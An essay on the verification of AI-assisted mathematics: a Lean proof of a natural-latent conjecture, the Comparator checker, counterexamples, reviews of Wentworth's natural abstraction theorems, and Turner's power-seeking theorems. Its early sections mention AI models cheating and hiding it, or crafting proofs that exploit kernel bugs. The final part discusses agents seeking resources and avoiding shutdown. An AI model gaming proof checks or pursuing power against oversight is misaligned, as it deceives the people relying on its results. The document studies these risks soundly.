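Models make such mistakes often. In an experiment that *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites, a check of meaning rejected 60.7% of syntactically valid Lean statements. That figure comes from translating many separate statements for a benchmark, so it is weak evidence about the error rate in a single theorem that several people have inspected. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes its model's instructions, which are not to weaken the claim, add assumptions, or choose definitions that make it vacuous, and to leave the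 faithful statement unproved if the model gets stuck.

### Was it the intended theorem?

One reader of Lorell's post had a team of models look for exploits in the Lean files and compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models found no problems, and the reader joked that the result was probably real unless the AIs were all conspiring. Someone replied that no conspiracy was needed, because a model reading another model's text might slip into the same frame of mind, including one in which it cheats and hides the cheating.

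A commenter then raised the more ordinary worry that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. In the commenter's experience, this happens even with short proofs that people can follow.

The best answer came from someone who had written their own Lean version of the conjecture, without AI, before Lorell's post appeared. They wrote code to connect it to Lorell's files, which gave them a proof of their own version. They then ran the result through Lean's *Comparator*, a checker designed for proofs from people or programs that might cheat.

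To use Comparator, the person checking the proof writes a challenge file containing the theorem with its proof left blank, and the other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer. It checks that the two statements match, including the definitions they use, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Finally, it runs everything through the kernel again.

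None of this helps if the challenge file is wrong. Jason Rute (2025) made this point in the Lean community's chat when he described a tool of this kind. He wanted whoever writes the reference statement to do so independently of the solution, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect it by hand. The commenter's version of the conjecture was independent of the solution, which is the hardest of these requirements to meet afterwards. Two people could still have misread the conjecture in the same way, but its definitions take only a few lines, and another participant had read Lorell's top-level definitions and thought they were right.

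The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel itself. Two weeks before Lorell's post, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even under Comparator. An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, so the risk comes mainly from a model producing a proof designed to exploit one. In December 2025, Rute wrote that proofs that exploit quirks of Lean had been rare so far but could become more common. He added that such an exploit could be as simple as putting contradictory assumptions before the theorem.

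The evidence for Lorell's theorem includes an independent statement, a hardened checker and people reading the definitions. This is much stronger than the evidence for the August 2025 proof, which readers had accepted based on its prose.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The worry about intended statements came true in a follow-up. A commenter, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT 5.6, announced a Lean proof that covered any number of observed variables, with a bound that depended on their number. The commenter had looked over the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them, but while writing the announcement realised that the original proof had given a bound for weak natural latents instead of the strong ones they had wanted.

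A latent is weakly redundant if it can still be recovered after any one observed variable is lost. It is strongly redundant if it can be recovered from any single observed variable. These conditions are the same for two variables, since losing one leaves exactly one, but they differ for three.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips and X₃ records whether they match. Let the latent be the list of all three values. It is a perfect weak natural latent, because any two variables determine the third, and therefore the whole list, and knowing the list leaves no uncertainty about the variables. But it is a poor strong natural latent, because a single variable leaves one bit of uncertainty about it.

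A theorem about weak latents doesn't give the result the commenter wanted. Applied to a good strong stochastic latent, it yields only a weak deterministic one, which might be impossible to recover from any single observation. Every line of the Lean proof was valid, so the kernel accepted it. The commenter has since added proofs for strong latents and for all the cases in between.

### Lowering the constant

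Lorell wanted a smaller constant mainly because he expected its proof to be more enlightening. He explained that if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on mechanisms that have little to do with why the theorem holds.

A commenter soon used Fable to reduce the constant to 698 and submitted the change to Lorell's Lean files. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, rebuilt the project from a clean copy and found no sorries and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The proof of 698 was valid, but Claude also found that the new bound applied to a quantity inside the proof. The two general theorems that a reader would cite still had 1771 in them, so they did not yet match the advertised number.

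Further work reduced the constant to 96, and the commenter who reported this was optimistic that it would soon reach single digits. With C = 96, if a stochastic latent has three errors of at most ε, then a deterministic latent exists with errors of at most 288ε. For the two fair coin flips, the theorem is informative when a stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.005 bits, which is about 18 times the earlier threshold.

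Other work has raised the lower bound on C. To show that C is at least 1.9, say, one only needs to find a distribution for which every deterministic latent has at least 1.9 times the total error of some stochastic latent. Small systems have few deterministic latents, so a computer can compare them all. But the errors contain logarithms, which the computer has to round, and rounding errors could make a false lower bound look valid. In 2025 both teams had made the opposite mistake, dismissing real counterexamples as rounding errors.

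A commenter who doubted that 1.838 was right asked Lorell whether a Lean proof that C is greater than 1.9 would be meaningful to him. Another commenter asked why the first doubted the value, then posted files putting C at 1.948 or more.

Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors by tracking an upper and a lower limit for every number. *Three Conjectures on Binary Channels for the Doubly Symmetric Binary Source* (2026) uses this method over 88 small regions in a proof about a fair bit and a noisy copy of it. The Lean kernel carries out that calculation itself, so readers don't have to trust a separate program.

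On these figures, the best possible C lies between 1.948 and 96. If the lower bound is right, the true value is larger than both the 1.838 that Lorell kept finding and anything Harwood and Gillen found in their searches of small systems.

### A stronger version that fails

One reader disliked summing the errors, because a deterministic latent could then have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one if its other errors were small enough to compensate. The reader wanted a theorem that capped the mediation error at the stochastic latent's level and then bounded the redundancy error alone. Another reader, who said the subject was over their head, posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had produced.

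Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of X that is wrong with probability q = 0.1. The latent V equals X with probability λ = 0.1 and is otherwise blank, like the mostly blank latents in the failed resampling proof.

X and Y share 0.531 bits of information when V is blank and none when V reveals X. V is blank nine times in ten, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531, or 0.478 bits. Someone who knows X learns nothing more about V from Y, so the first redundancy error is zero. Someone who knows only Y has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, which V removes one time in ten, so the second redundancy error is 0.0469 bits.

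The reader's theorem would require a deterministic latent Γ with a mediation error of at most 0.478 bits and a redundancy error not much above 0.0469. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is just too high.

The redundancy errors of the alternatives can be calculated from a two-by-two grid, with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y. A deterministic latent Γ gives each cell a label. If the two cells in a row have different labels, knowing X leaves some doubt about Γ, and likewise for columns and Y. Each row and column has probability 1/2, and one of its cells is nine times as likely as the other, so a row or column with mixed labels adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy error.

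A row or column can't be the only one mixed, because the other three would connect all four cells and force them to share a label. Any latent that isn't constant must therefore have a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. Copying X achieves exactly this, with no mediation error. The lowest-error deterministic latent that meets the cap thus has 10 times the error of V. The ratio is 1/λ for any q, so at λ = 0.001 it would be 1,000.

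Lorell's theorem still holds in this example. V has a total error of 0.525 bits and the copy of X has 0.469, so the deterministic latent is better when all the errors are counted. Loosening the cap slightly would also remove the problem. If Γ could have a mediation error 1.12 times that of V, the constant would qualify, and its redundancy error is zero.

V beats the deterministic latents under the strict cap because it is a mixture. In effect, it copies X with a fixed probability and otherwise outputs a constant, so its errors fall between those of the copy and the constant. A deterministic latent has to be one or the other. The reader who had suggested the stronger theorem agreed that it was false and started work on a weaker version.

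### A proof without an explanation

Claude Opus 5's counterexample takes about a page, and anyone can check it with a calculator. It also shows why the strict cap fails and how much slack would be enough. Lorell's theorem has much stronger formal verification, but nobody in the discussion could explain as clearly why it is true.

A reader asked Lorell why such a simple problem had turned out to be so hard. The reader suggested that mathematicians might be missing an intermediate theory in which the proof would be short, or that the conjecture might be somewhat artificial. Lorell had no idea, but he hoped to find the answer in a simpler proof.

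Harwood and Gillen's failed attempts show some of the difficulty. They had noticed that stochastic latents can often be written as mixtures of deterministic ones, and they tried to use this to relate the errors. The standard inequality for mixtures showed that the stochastic error couldn't be too large, but they needed to show that it couldn't be too small. When they tried inequalities that run in the opposite direction, they got a factor that grew without limit in some cases. The 2026 proof must avoid this obstacle, but it is hard to say where without a readable version.

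According to Claude Opus 5, the proof of the 698 bound uses maximal correlation, the strongest correlation obtainable between some function of X and some function of Y. It also uses a form of Hölder's inequality, a standard way of bounding the average of a product. Both tools are familiar, but knowing that the proof uses them isn't enough to understand how it works.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes turning ordinary geometry proofs into Lean proofs that follow the same steps, so that people can use the formal version to study and teach as well as to check correctness. That wasn't possible here, because no valid human proof existed for the models to follow. Someone would instead have to extract a readable argument from the Lean files.

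The 2025 proof was invalid, but it suggested what the deterministic latent would look like. In the bathroom example, it was roughly whether the mirror fogs. The new theorem guarantees that a good deterministic latent exists but doesn't show how to build one. For a very small system, a computer can find one by trying every possibility, but if X and Y have ten values each, there are more than 10¹¹⁵ ways to group their hundred combinations. Lorell said he would like a constructive proof, which would show how to build the latent.

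The reader who had proposed the stronger theorem called the problem a fun challenge but doubted that it was particularly important to research on natural abstractions. The commenter who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant once someone found one.

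## Earlier natural abstraction theorems: a written review and a counterexample from the authors

Natural latents grew out of the broader natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth began developing around 2020. The LessWrong topic page *Natural Abstraction* splits the hypothesis into two claims, that the information about a system that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same simple summaries.

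In 2021 Wentworth posted two theorems, with proof sketches, that he hoped would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. No one wrote out either proof in full for about a year and a half, until Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan did so in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review posted on 16 March 2023. Both theorems held up, but several claims that Wentworth had connected to them were unproven, overstated or probably false.

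### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next and errors accumulate. Wentworth modelled this as a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends only on the one before it. The information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off.

The telephone theorem is about what a listener far along a chain of messages can infer. Someone who hears Mₙ has a probability distribution over the original message, P(M₀|Mₙ). When n is large, this distribution is nearly always nearly the same as those of later listeners.

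Chan's proof starts from an identity that holds for any such chain:

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ).

Once the information has levelled off, the left side is tiny, so the right side is too. Mₙ therefore reveals almost nothing about M₀ to someone who already knows Mₙ₊ₖ, and the two listeners' distributions must be close. This last step is valid because a small KL divergence implies that two distributions are close. The August 2025 proof needed the invalid reverse inference, that close distributions have a small KL divergence.

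In his appendix, Wentworth had proved the case in which two messages carry exactly the same information about the original. In that case, some quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next, which he called a deterministic constraint. He later summarised the theorem as saying that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and that only exact constraints can conserve it.

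That summary is too strong, and his original post contains an exception. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of a third, throws the third away, then cuts two strings to match each of the new ones, and so on. Suppose each cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm. With a single copy at each stage, the error would reach about 10 mm after 100 stages and keep growing. But because the number of strings doubles at each stage, the errors in the average length largely cancel. By the tenth stage, the new error in the average is about 0.03 mm, and the total error never exceeds about 1 mm. Some information about the original length therefore survives indefinitely, even though the probability that the average stays exactly the same from one stage to the next is zero.

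Wentworth had discussed this loophole at length in 2021. An appendix to the review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, points out that he left it out of a later project update, so anyone who learned the theorem from the update would probably have misunderstood it.

The other overstatement was about the summary's size. Wentworth cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary. But if every player passes on a million-bit message perfectly, the theorem still holds and the summary is a million bits long. In one post he called the low-dimension claim "basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet addressed the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues objected that the claim was entirely about dimension.

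### The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The original Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem is a 1930s result in statistics about when data can be compressed without losing relevant information. For example, if the heights of n people are drawn from a normal distribution, the sum of the heights and the sum of their squares contain all the information in the data about the mean and variance, however large n is. According to the theorem, under some regularity conditions, a summary of fixed size is possible only for distributions in the exponential family, which includes the normal and the Poisson.

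The classical theorem assumes independent measurements. Wentworth extended it to variables in a sparse network, where each one interacts directly with only a few others. Suppose there are n variables X, and a summary made up of far fewer than n numbers captures everything they reveal about some parameters Θ. Then

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X)] · h(X) · (a few exceptional factors).

Here each gᵢ depends on only a few neighbouring variables, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Most of the distribution therefore has the exponential-family form, though a small number of variables may not fit it. Lang proved this formally and showed that it also holds for networks without arrows, but he left some regularity conditions to be clarified.

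Wentworth wanted the theorem because exponential-family distributions are compact. A program could store an abstraction as a few functions and weights instead of a table with an entry for every possible state of the system. But to use the theorem this way, he had to show that abstractions meet its assumptions.

### A proof its author had already given up

His attempt defined abstraction differently, as redundant information, which can be recovered from many parts of a system. For example, the speed of a spinning gear can be worked out from any patch of it, unlike the velocity of one particular atom, which can't be worked out from distant patches.

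To make this precise, Wentworth imagined redrawing the observed variables one at a time, each from its distribution given all the others. (In the 2025 proof, he and Lorell redrew the latent.) Information that survives endless redrawing is redundant. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Redrawing either particle's position leaves it on the same side as the other, so the side is redundant information.

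Wentworth hoped to apply the generalised theorem to the variables left at the end of this process. This required them to form a sparse network, as the original variables did, and he stated that they would in the first theorem of his post on redundant information. He told the reviewers privately that his proof sketch for this theorem was wrong. In 2022 he had announced a proof that abstractions lead to exponential-family distributions, but it depended on the theorem and failed too. He thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

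The reviewers therefore didn't find this invalid step. They got its author to talk about it and then told everyone else. Their findings on the main mathematical claims were:

| Claim | Status in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Sound, with a full proof by Chan |
| Generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem | Sound, with a proof by Lang and some regularity conditions to clarify |
| Telephone summaries depend only on redundant information | Proof sketch only |
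| The smallest latent that makes the variables independent depends only on redundant information | Informal argument only |
| Redrawing the variables preserves the sparse network | Proof sketch wrong, claim possibly false |
| Abstractions lead to exponential-family distributions | Proof wrong, claim probably false |

Wentworth had written in the redundant information post that he would mostly ignore the technical subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The reviewers remarked that no mathematician had done so, and they thought researchers shouldn't count on others to formalise their work unless somebody is doing it.

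Readers had raised some of the same points in the comments under the telephone post. One observed that a picture loses detail steadily as you walk away from it, and suggested asking how far information travels instead of whether it travels forever. In answer to another question, Wentworth acknowledged that the generalised theorem didn't rule out high-dimensional connections between distant parts, and said he hoped to find conditions that would. The thread also contains a comment that his text had no proof for the case where a listener's beliefs converge without ever becoming constant. Nobody followed up these remarks with a full proof.

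### How Wentworth replied

Wentworth accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the low-dimension claim basically proven. He had treated deterministic constraints as low-dimensional because they usually are in physics, but he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

He also agreed that the theorems' focus on infinite limits was a problem. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would erase any information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. Most abstractions that people use are similarly limited in range, so a theorem about what persists in the infinite limit doesn't cover them.

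Wentworth defended his informality. He argued that the right formal setting would involve finite approximations, which he didn't yet know how to handle, and that polishing proofs in the wrong setting would waste effort. He also thought academic incentives push people to make their work defensible at the expense of finding out what is true. One reviewer sympathised but hadn't realised from the posts that Wentworth saw his results this way, and expected that finding non-trivial finite versions would be most of the work. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

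A dispute about the choice of variables remained unsettled. The two particles can also be described by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Resampling the centre of mass can move both particles across the line together, so the side they are on is no longer redundant information. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local and that this strongly favours some descriptions over others. The reviewer answered that physicists use centres of mass all the time. I think the reviewer has the stronger argument, at least until someone states which descriptions count as local.

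One of the review's authors later stood by its critiques but regretted not stating the overall disagreement more sharply, since Wentworth's writing was still far more optimistic than the reviewers were.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published his own review twelve days after theirs. He had questioned Wentworth more than a year earlier, partly during about 36 hours of travel together. He doubted that the theorems supported what Wentworth said about them, though he mostly didn't dispute that they were true.

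One theorem they discussed was about redundant information in an infinite collection of variables. It applied to any quantity with finite entropy that depends on those variables, and to any infinite sequence of the variables. According to the theorem, once the redundant information is known, the variables far along the sequence reveal almost nothing more about the quantity.

Soares found a counterexample in which the sequence repeats one variable forever and the quantity is that same variable, so the far end of the sequence reveals it completely. Wentworth replied that the variables in the sequence had to be distinct. Adding this missing condition repairs the theorem but restricts it to infinitely many variables. Soares wanted to understand concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He then built an infinite example whose information content differed from the limit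 of its finite approximations, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen.

The review's appendix sketches a newer result of Wentworth's that does work for finite systems. Suppose 1,000 variables together carry information about a target with 10 bits of entropy, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The losses can't total more than 10 bits, so at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables would lose at most 0.01 bits. The result is correct, but it doesn't show that anything interesting is left by that stage.

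Soares objected that the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem rests on an assumption nearly as strong as its conclusion. Wentworth had been treating a small set of parameters as if it guaranteed a small summary of the data. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a counterexample. Its centre is a single number, but no summary of fixed size captures all the information a sample contains about it. Wentworth called this a "great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked Soares.

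A third example involved no advanced mathematics. Wentworth had argued that a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Alice refuses a deal that costs her $1 and earns Bob $3, Bob refuses the reverse deal, and each misses out on $2. Soares pointed out that two capable traders would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract in advance. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. Soares thought most of the work was in reducing an abstract claim to two people and two deals, after which the mistake was easy to see. The first version of his post garbled the example, and a commenter corrected it twice.

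Soares considered the charitable reading that Wentworth had meant the theorems only to be suggestive, but Wentworth rejected it when he saw a draft. He wrote in the comments that he had talked with Soares when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard finite approximations would be, though he doubted that this explained all of the disagreement. Another reader, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative. People who knew the theorems only from the posts had no such conversations to rely on.

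### The tiny mixtures counterexample

By 2024 Wentworth and Lorell had a theorem about natural latents that covers finite systems. If two agents assign the same probabilities to the observed variables, and each uses a natural latent, the two latents contain approximately the same information about those variables. Real agents never agree exactly, so the obvious next step was to show that the latents stay similar when the agents' distributions are merely close in KL divergence.

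In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that this is false. Their example is a communication line that carries a million random bits, with input X₁ and output X₂. If the line works, X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million unrelated random bits.

An optimist gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that the line is broken, and a pessimist gives the same probability that it works. If both were certain, the KL divergence would be a million bits in one direction and infinite in the other. With these small doubts, it is about 50 bits in either direction. When the output matches the input, the optimist had given that observation about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that the pessimist had, and the ratio is reversed when it doesn't match.

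The optimist's natural latent is the message. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the message, and it can nearly always be recovered from either end of the line. The pessimist's natural latent is a constant, because for the pessimist X₁ and X₂ are already almost independent. Both latents are natural to within about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, but the optimist's contains a million bits of information about the observed variables and the pessimist's contains none.

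Changing the numbers can make the gap arbitrarily large. With an n-bit line and doubts of 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits, the errors are about n/2ᵏ bits, and the latents differ by n bits. If k is 100 and n is 2⁵⁰, the errors are below 10⁻¹⁵ bits and the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits.

A small change to the example shows that the theorem also fails for agents who disagree by much less than 50 bits. Suppose the line is switched on only one day in 5,000, and both ends can tell when it is off. The agents disagree only about the days when it is on, so the divergence falls to 0.01 bits, but their latents still differ by an average of 200 bits.

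The counterexample ruled out only an extension that Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for. They didn't have to withdraw a published theorem, because their earlier results assumed that both agents had the same distribution. They reported the failure in the title of a new post, where it is much easier to find than a correction in a comment thread.

They suggested measuring closeness differently, assuming a single true distribution, or adding a requirement that would exclude fragile latents. The third option looked promising because a less fragile latent can be built by redrawing each observed variable given all the others and treating the redrawn copies as the latent. In the example, the two agents' versions of this latent still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the line.

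On 9 July Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that something similar holds in general. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the agents' disagreement about one variable given the others is at most their total disagreement. Summing over n variables gives a bound of n times the original divergence. For the communication line, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits, which is exact. They called the bound mediocre because it could be far too loose for systems with many variables, and suggested using only a few variables at a time.

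Commenters mostly discussed whether the original theorem was a desirable result. One reader argued that a single decisive experiment can overturn a scientist's picture of the brain, so a small update should be able to change which abstractions someone uses. The same reader doubted that KL divergence was the right way to compare the agents, more than a year before the 2025 fault led Wentworth and Lorell to ask the same question. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep one latent for a working line and another for a broken one, with a probability for each, rather than derive a single latent from the mixture.

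## The power-seeking theorems: missing conditions and claims that went further than the proofs

AI systems with very different goals might pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants people to look happy would both do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and Steve Omohundro (in 2008) and Nick Bostrom (in 2012) defended it with informal arguments. In December 2019 Alex Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, posted a mathematical version of it on the Alignment Forum, along with a paper on arXiv.

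Turner's theorems mostly stood up to the criticism that followed, but when he and others wrote about them, they often left out conditions or claimed more than the proofs established.

### Rewards, discounting and POWER

Turner's theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of decisions in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every state a number, which is the reward the agent collects each time it is in that state. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now is worth γᵗ. When γ is near 0 only the next step matters, and when it is near 1 the distant future matters most. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the largest possible discounted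 total. The total it gets when starting in state s is called the optimal value V*(s).

Turner defined the POWER of a state as the average optimal value from that state when nobody knows the agent's reward function. He used capitals to separate it from the everyday word. For a distribution over reward functions,

POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front puts POWER on the same scale as a single reward.

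In one of Turner's examples, an agent can either eat candy or wait. Candy is a terminal state, so the agent stays there and collects its reward at every step. Waiting leads to a choice between two terminal states, a chocolate bar and a hug. Each state's reward is drawn separately from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). The best of n such rewards averages n/(n+1), so the POWER of candy is 1/2 and the POWER of waiting is 2/3.

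If γ is close to 1, nearly all the value comes from the terminal state where the agent ends up. The three terminal states are equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal with probability 2/3. If γ is close to 0, the agent compares only the rewards for candy and waiting, and the probability is 1/2. In between, the probability is 1/2 + γ/6.

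### The claim of December 2019

The original post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. An early version of the paper discussed a public debate among well-known AI researchers and said the sceptics' positions were "contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems".

Turner had misinterpreted one of his results. In *2019 Review Rewrite*, written a year later, he credits Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah with pointing this out, and says he quickly amended the post and published a follow-up explanation. The post's title, which had called power-seeking "provably" convergent, also gained the word "often".

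The follow-up distinguishes how much each move contributes to the agent's present POWER from how much POWER the agent would have after that move. In the candy example, the agent's POWER at the start is 3/4 when γ is near 1. Each of the three terminal states contributes 1/4, so waiting contributes 1/2 and candy 1/4. Turner's theorem relates these contributions to the probability that each move is optimal. With uniform rewards, if one move contributes more than 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. Many readers had taken the theorem to mean that the agent will usually move to whichever state has more POWER, which is sometimes false.

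A commenter asked where the factor of two came from. Turner compared it to a tax under which everyone pays between 50 cents and $1. If the west of a city pays $99 and the east pays $1, the west has at least 99 people and the east has at most two, so the west has at least 49.5 times as many. (Turner's comment has 44.5, a slip in the division.)

He found another problem himself in the follow-up's proof sketches for rewards that aren't IID, and later removed them with a note that "the actual non-IID theorems look different than I thought".

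The wording changed again after Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, asked what was converging, since an optimal policy doesn't approach anything. Turner renamed the phenomenon "robust instrumentality", but the term didn't catch on and he returned to the earlier name.

Turner reported that two reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were very positive and a third was very negative. He said the third had found real shortcomings, which he had since fixed, but he didn't list them.

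### A counterexample with the wrong number

After the first correction, Turner wondered whether another theorem might prove the general claim, but he found a counterexample. An agent in state 1 can go up to state 2, where it stays forever, or right to state 3, which leads to state 4 and then to a choice between states 5 and 6. Going right keeps a choice open, so by any reasonable definition it leads to more power.

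The rewards in this example are IID but not uniform. The chance that a reward is below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. An agent that goes up collects the same random reward repeatedly, while an agent that goes right gets a weighted average of several. The median reward (0.707) is higher than the mean (0.667). An average of several rewards tends to be close to the mean, so a single reward is slightly more likely than not to be higher than the average.

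Turner wrote that at γ = 0.12 going up has about a 91% chance of being optimal, and that the "vast majority" of agents would do it. His own formula gives a much lower figure. The average for going right is

Y = 0.88 R(3) + 0.1056 R(4) + 0.0144 max[R(5), R(6)],

and the probability that R(2) is at least Y is 1 − E[Y²], which comes to 0.509. There is a quick way to see that 91% can't be right. Y is at least 0.88 times R(3), and R(2) exceeds that with probability 0.61, so 61% is an upper limit.

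The counterexample still works, because 50.9% is more than half and State 3 has the higher POWER, 0.683 against 0.667. Most optimal agents therefore choose the less powerful state, but only by a very small majority. A reader who trusted the 91% would think the general claim fails much more badly than this example shows.

The rewritten post replaced the general claim with sufficient conditions. When γ is close enough to 1, an action that gives access to strictly more terminal options than another is more likely to be optimal, provided that the two sets of options don't overlap. Turner warned that they can overlap. For example, going to the airport opens up many destinations for most people, but someone whose private jet can leave from anywhere can already reach them.

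### From random rewards to permuted ones

The assumption of IID rewards is unrealistic, since a designer doesn't choose each state's reward by drawing a random number. Turner looked on and off for half a year for a way to drop the assumption and announced one in June 2021.

Turner's new theorems rely on counting permutations. Suppose candy, chocolate and a hug have rewards of 5, 3 and 1 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and candy gets the 5 in two of them. For an agent that cares only about the long run, waiting is optimal in the other four. The same count works for any three different numbers, without any assumption about how likely each arrangement is. Turner called the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit.

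The general argument applies when one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to. Swapping the matching states then turns any reward function that favours the smaller region into one that favours the larger, so at least half of the reward functions in every orbit favour the larger region at least weakly. A figure in the later version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) shows two such regions to the left and right of a starting state. On 21 July 2021 Turner added a note to the 2019 post that "the theorems no longer require the IID assumption". By the time Filan (2021) interviewed Turner for a podcast, Shah, who had helped to catch the first error, was a co-author of the paper.

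"Most reward functions" now had a precise but unusual meaning. Shah's newsletter summary compared a small shop that sells books and video games with a supermarket that sells many kinds of goods. For every reward function that favours the small shop because of its books, there is another that favours the supermarket because of its food. But if we already know that the agent likes books and doesn't care about food, the second reward function is very unlikely, and its existence tells us little.

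Turner answered that a preference for simple reward functions wouldn't avoid the problem. A short program can take a reward function that doesn't favour power and swap the states, so the power-seeking version is only slightly more complicated. If the swap takes 15 extra bits of code, the proof guarantees that power-seeking reward functions are at least 1/32,768 as probable as the others. Turner agreed that this bound was weak, and expected the true share to be much larger. The proof alone doesn't show that the probability is "non-negligible", as his heading called it, though it may well be.

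He also conjectured that having many more options would produce a much stronger tendency. In 2022 he and his adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, proved a version of this. For example, when one direction offers 500 times as many options as the other, the reward functions that favour it outnumber those that favour the other by at least 500 to one.

### Ofer's objections

A commenter called Ofer wrote under the June 2021 post that they had spent more than 40 hours reading, thinking about and discussing the paper. They counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and couldn't find a simple description of the environments the main claim applied to. They thought nobody should cite the paper as a proof of a core argument about AI risk.

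Few other readers had looked so closely. Adam Shimi spent May 2021 studying Turner's research, with regular calls to Turner, and defended the paper in a reply to Ofer. He wrote in *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* that he had studied the theorems in detail but had not read the proofs "except in one or two cases".

In May 2022, Ofer summarized the objections in an EA Forum comment on a talk by Joe Carlsmith, who had cited the work as a formal result covering a large class of objectives. The comment lists four situations where the theorems may not apply: random environments, cycles in the state graph, states with a reversible action, and states where only the less powerful action leads to a cycle of a certain length. The objections led to changes in several descriptions of the theorems, though the discussions contain no record of changes to the theorems themselves.

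#### Cycles and reversible actions

Take four states connected like this, and let the agent also stay put in any of them:

Z ↔ S → A → B

The agent starts in S. It can go to Z and come back, but it can't return from A or B. If rewards are IID and uniform and γ is close to 1, an optimal agent ends up in the best state it can reach.

| Action in S | States still reachable | POWER of the next state | Probability that it is optimal |
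|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | S, Z, A, B | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| Go to Z | S, Z, A, B | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| Go to A | A, B | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Going to Z keeps every option open, but it is optimal only when Z is the best state. An agent that wants A or B has no reason to visit Z first. So the action with the lowest POWER is the most likely to be optimal.

Shah constructed this graph after an exchange with Ofer. His newsletter summary had excluded actions that leave the agent where it is, and Ofer suggested that longer cycles caused the same problem. Shah replied that Ofer's example didn't work as stated, but that after thinking about it "a third time" he did need to exclude cycles. He changed the summary to require that the two actions lead to disjoint parts of the state space, and Ofer reported seeing no more counterexamples.

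Turner pointed out that his theorem already assumed that the agent couldn't get back to S after taking either action. The summary had left out this condition, so the correction changed only the prose.

Ofer's own example was a car on a one-way street with five states in a row. The car can stay where it is or move to the next state, and the last state represents being shut down. In the first state, staying for good is optimal only if that state is the best of the five, so moving on is optimal with probability 4/5. In the next two states, the probability is 3/4 and 2/3. But every move forward gives up an option, so POWER falls from 5/6 in the first state to 1/2 in the last. Most optimal agents therefore give up POWER in three of the five states.

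Turner replied that the example supported his point, because four agents out of five still end up somewhere other than the last state. Both were right, since Turner was talking about where agents end up and Ofer about what they do at each step, but the paper's abstract could be read as a claim about each step. When Ofer asked which condition the street violated, Turner answered that the two actions must lead to disjoint sets of final cycles. He agreed that the paper didn't state this general principle and that it needed fixing.

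#### Randomness

For agents that care about the long run, the theorems compare lists of the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. After the states are relabelled, one action's lists must exactly match some of the other action's lists. This condition is hard to satisfy when the environment is random.

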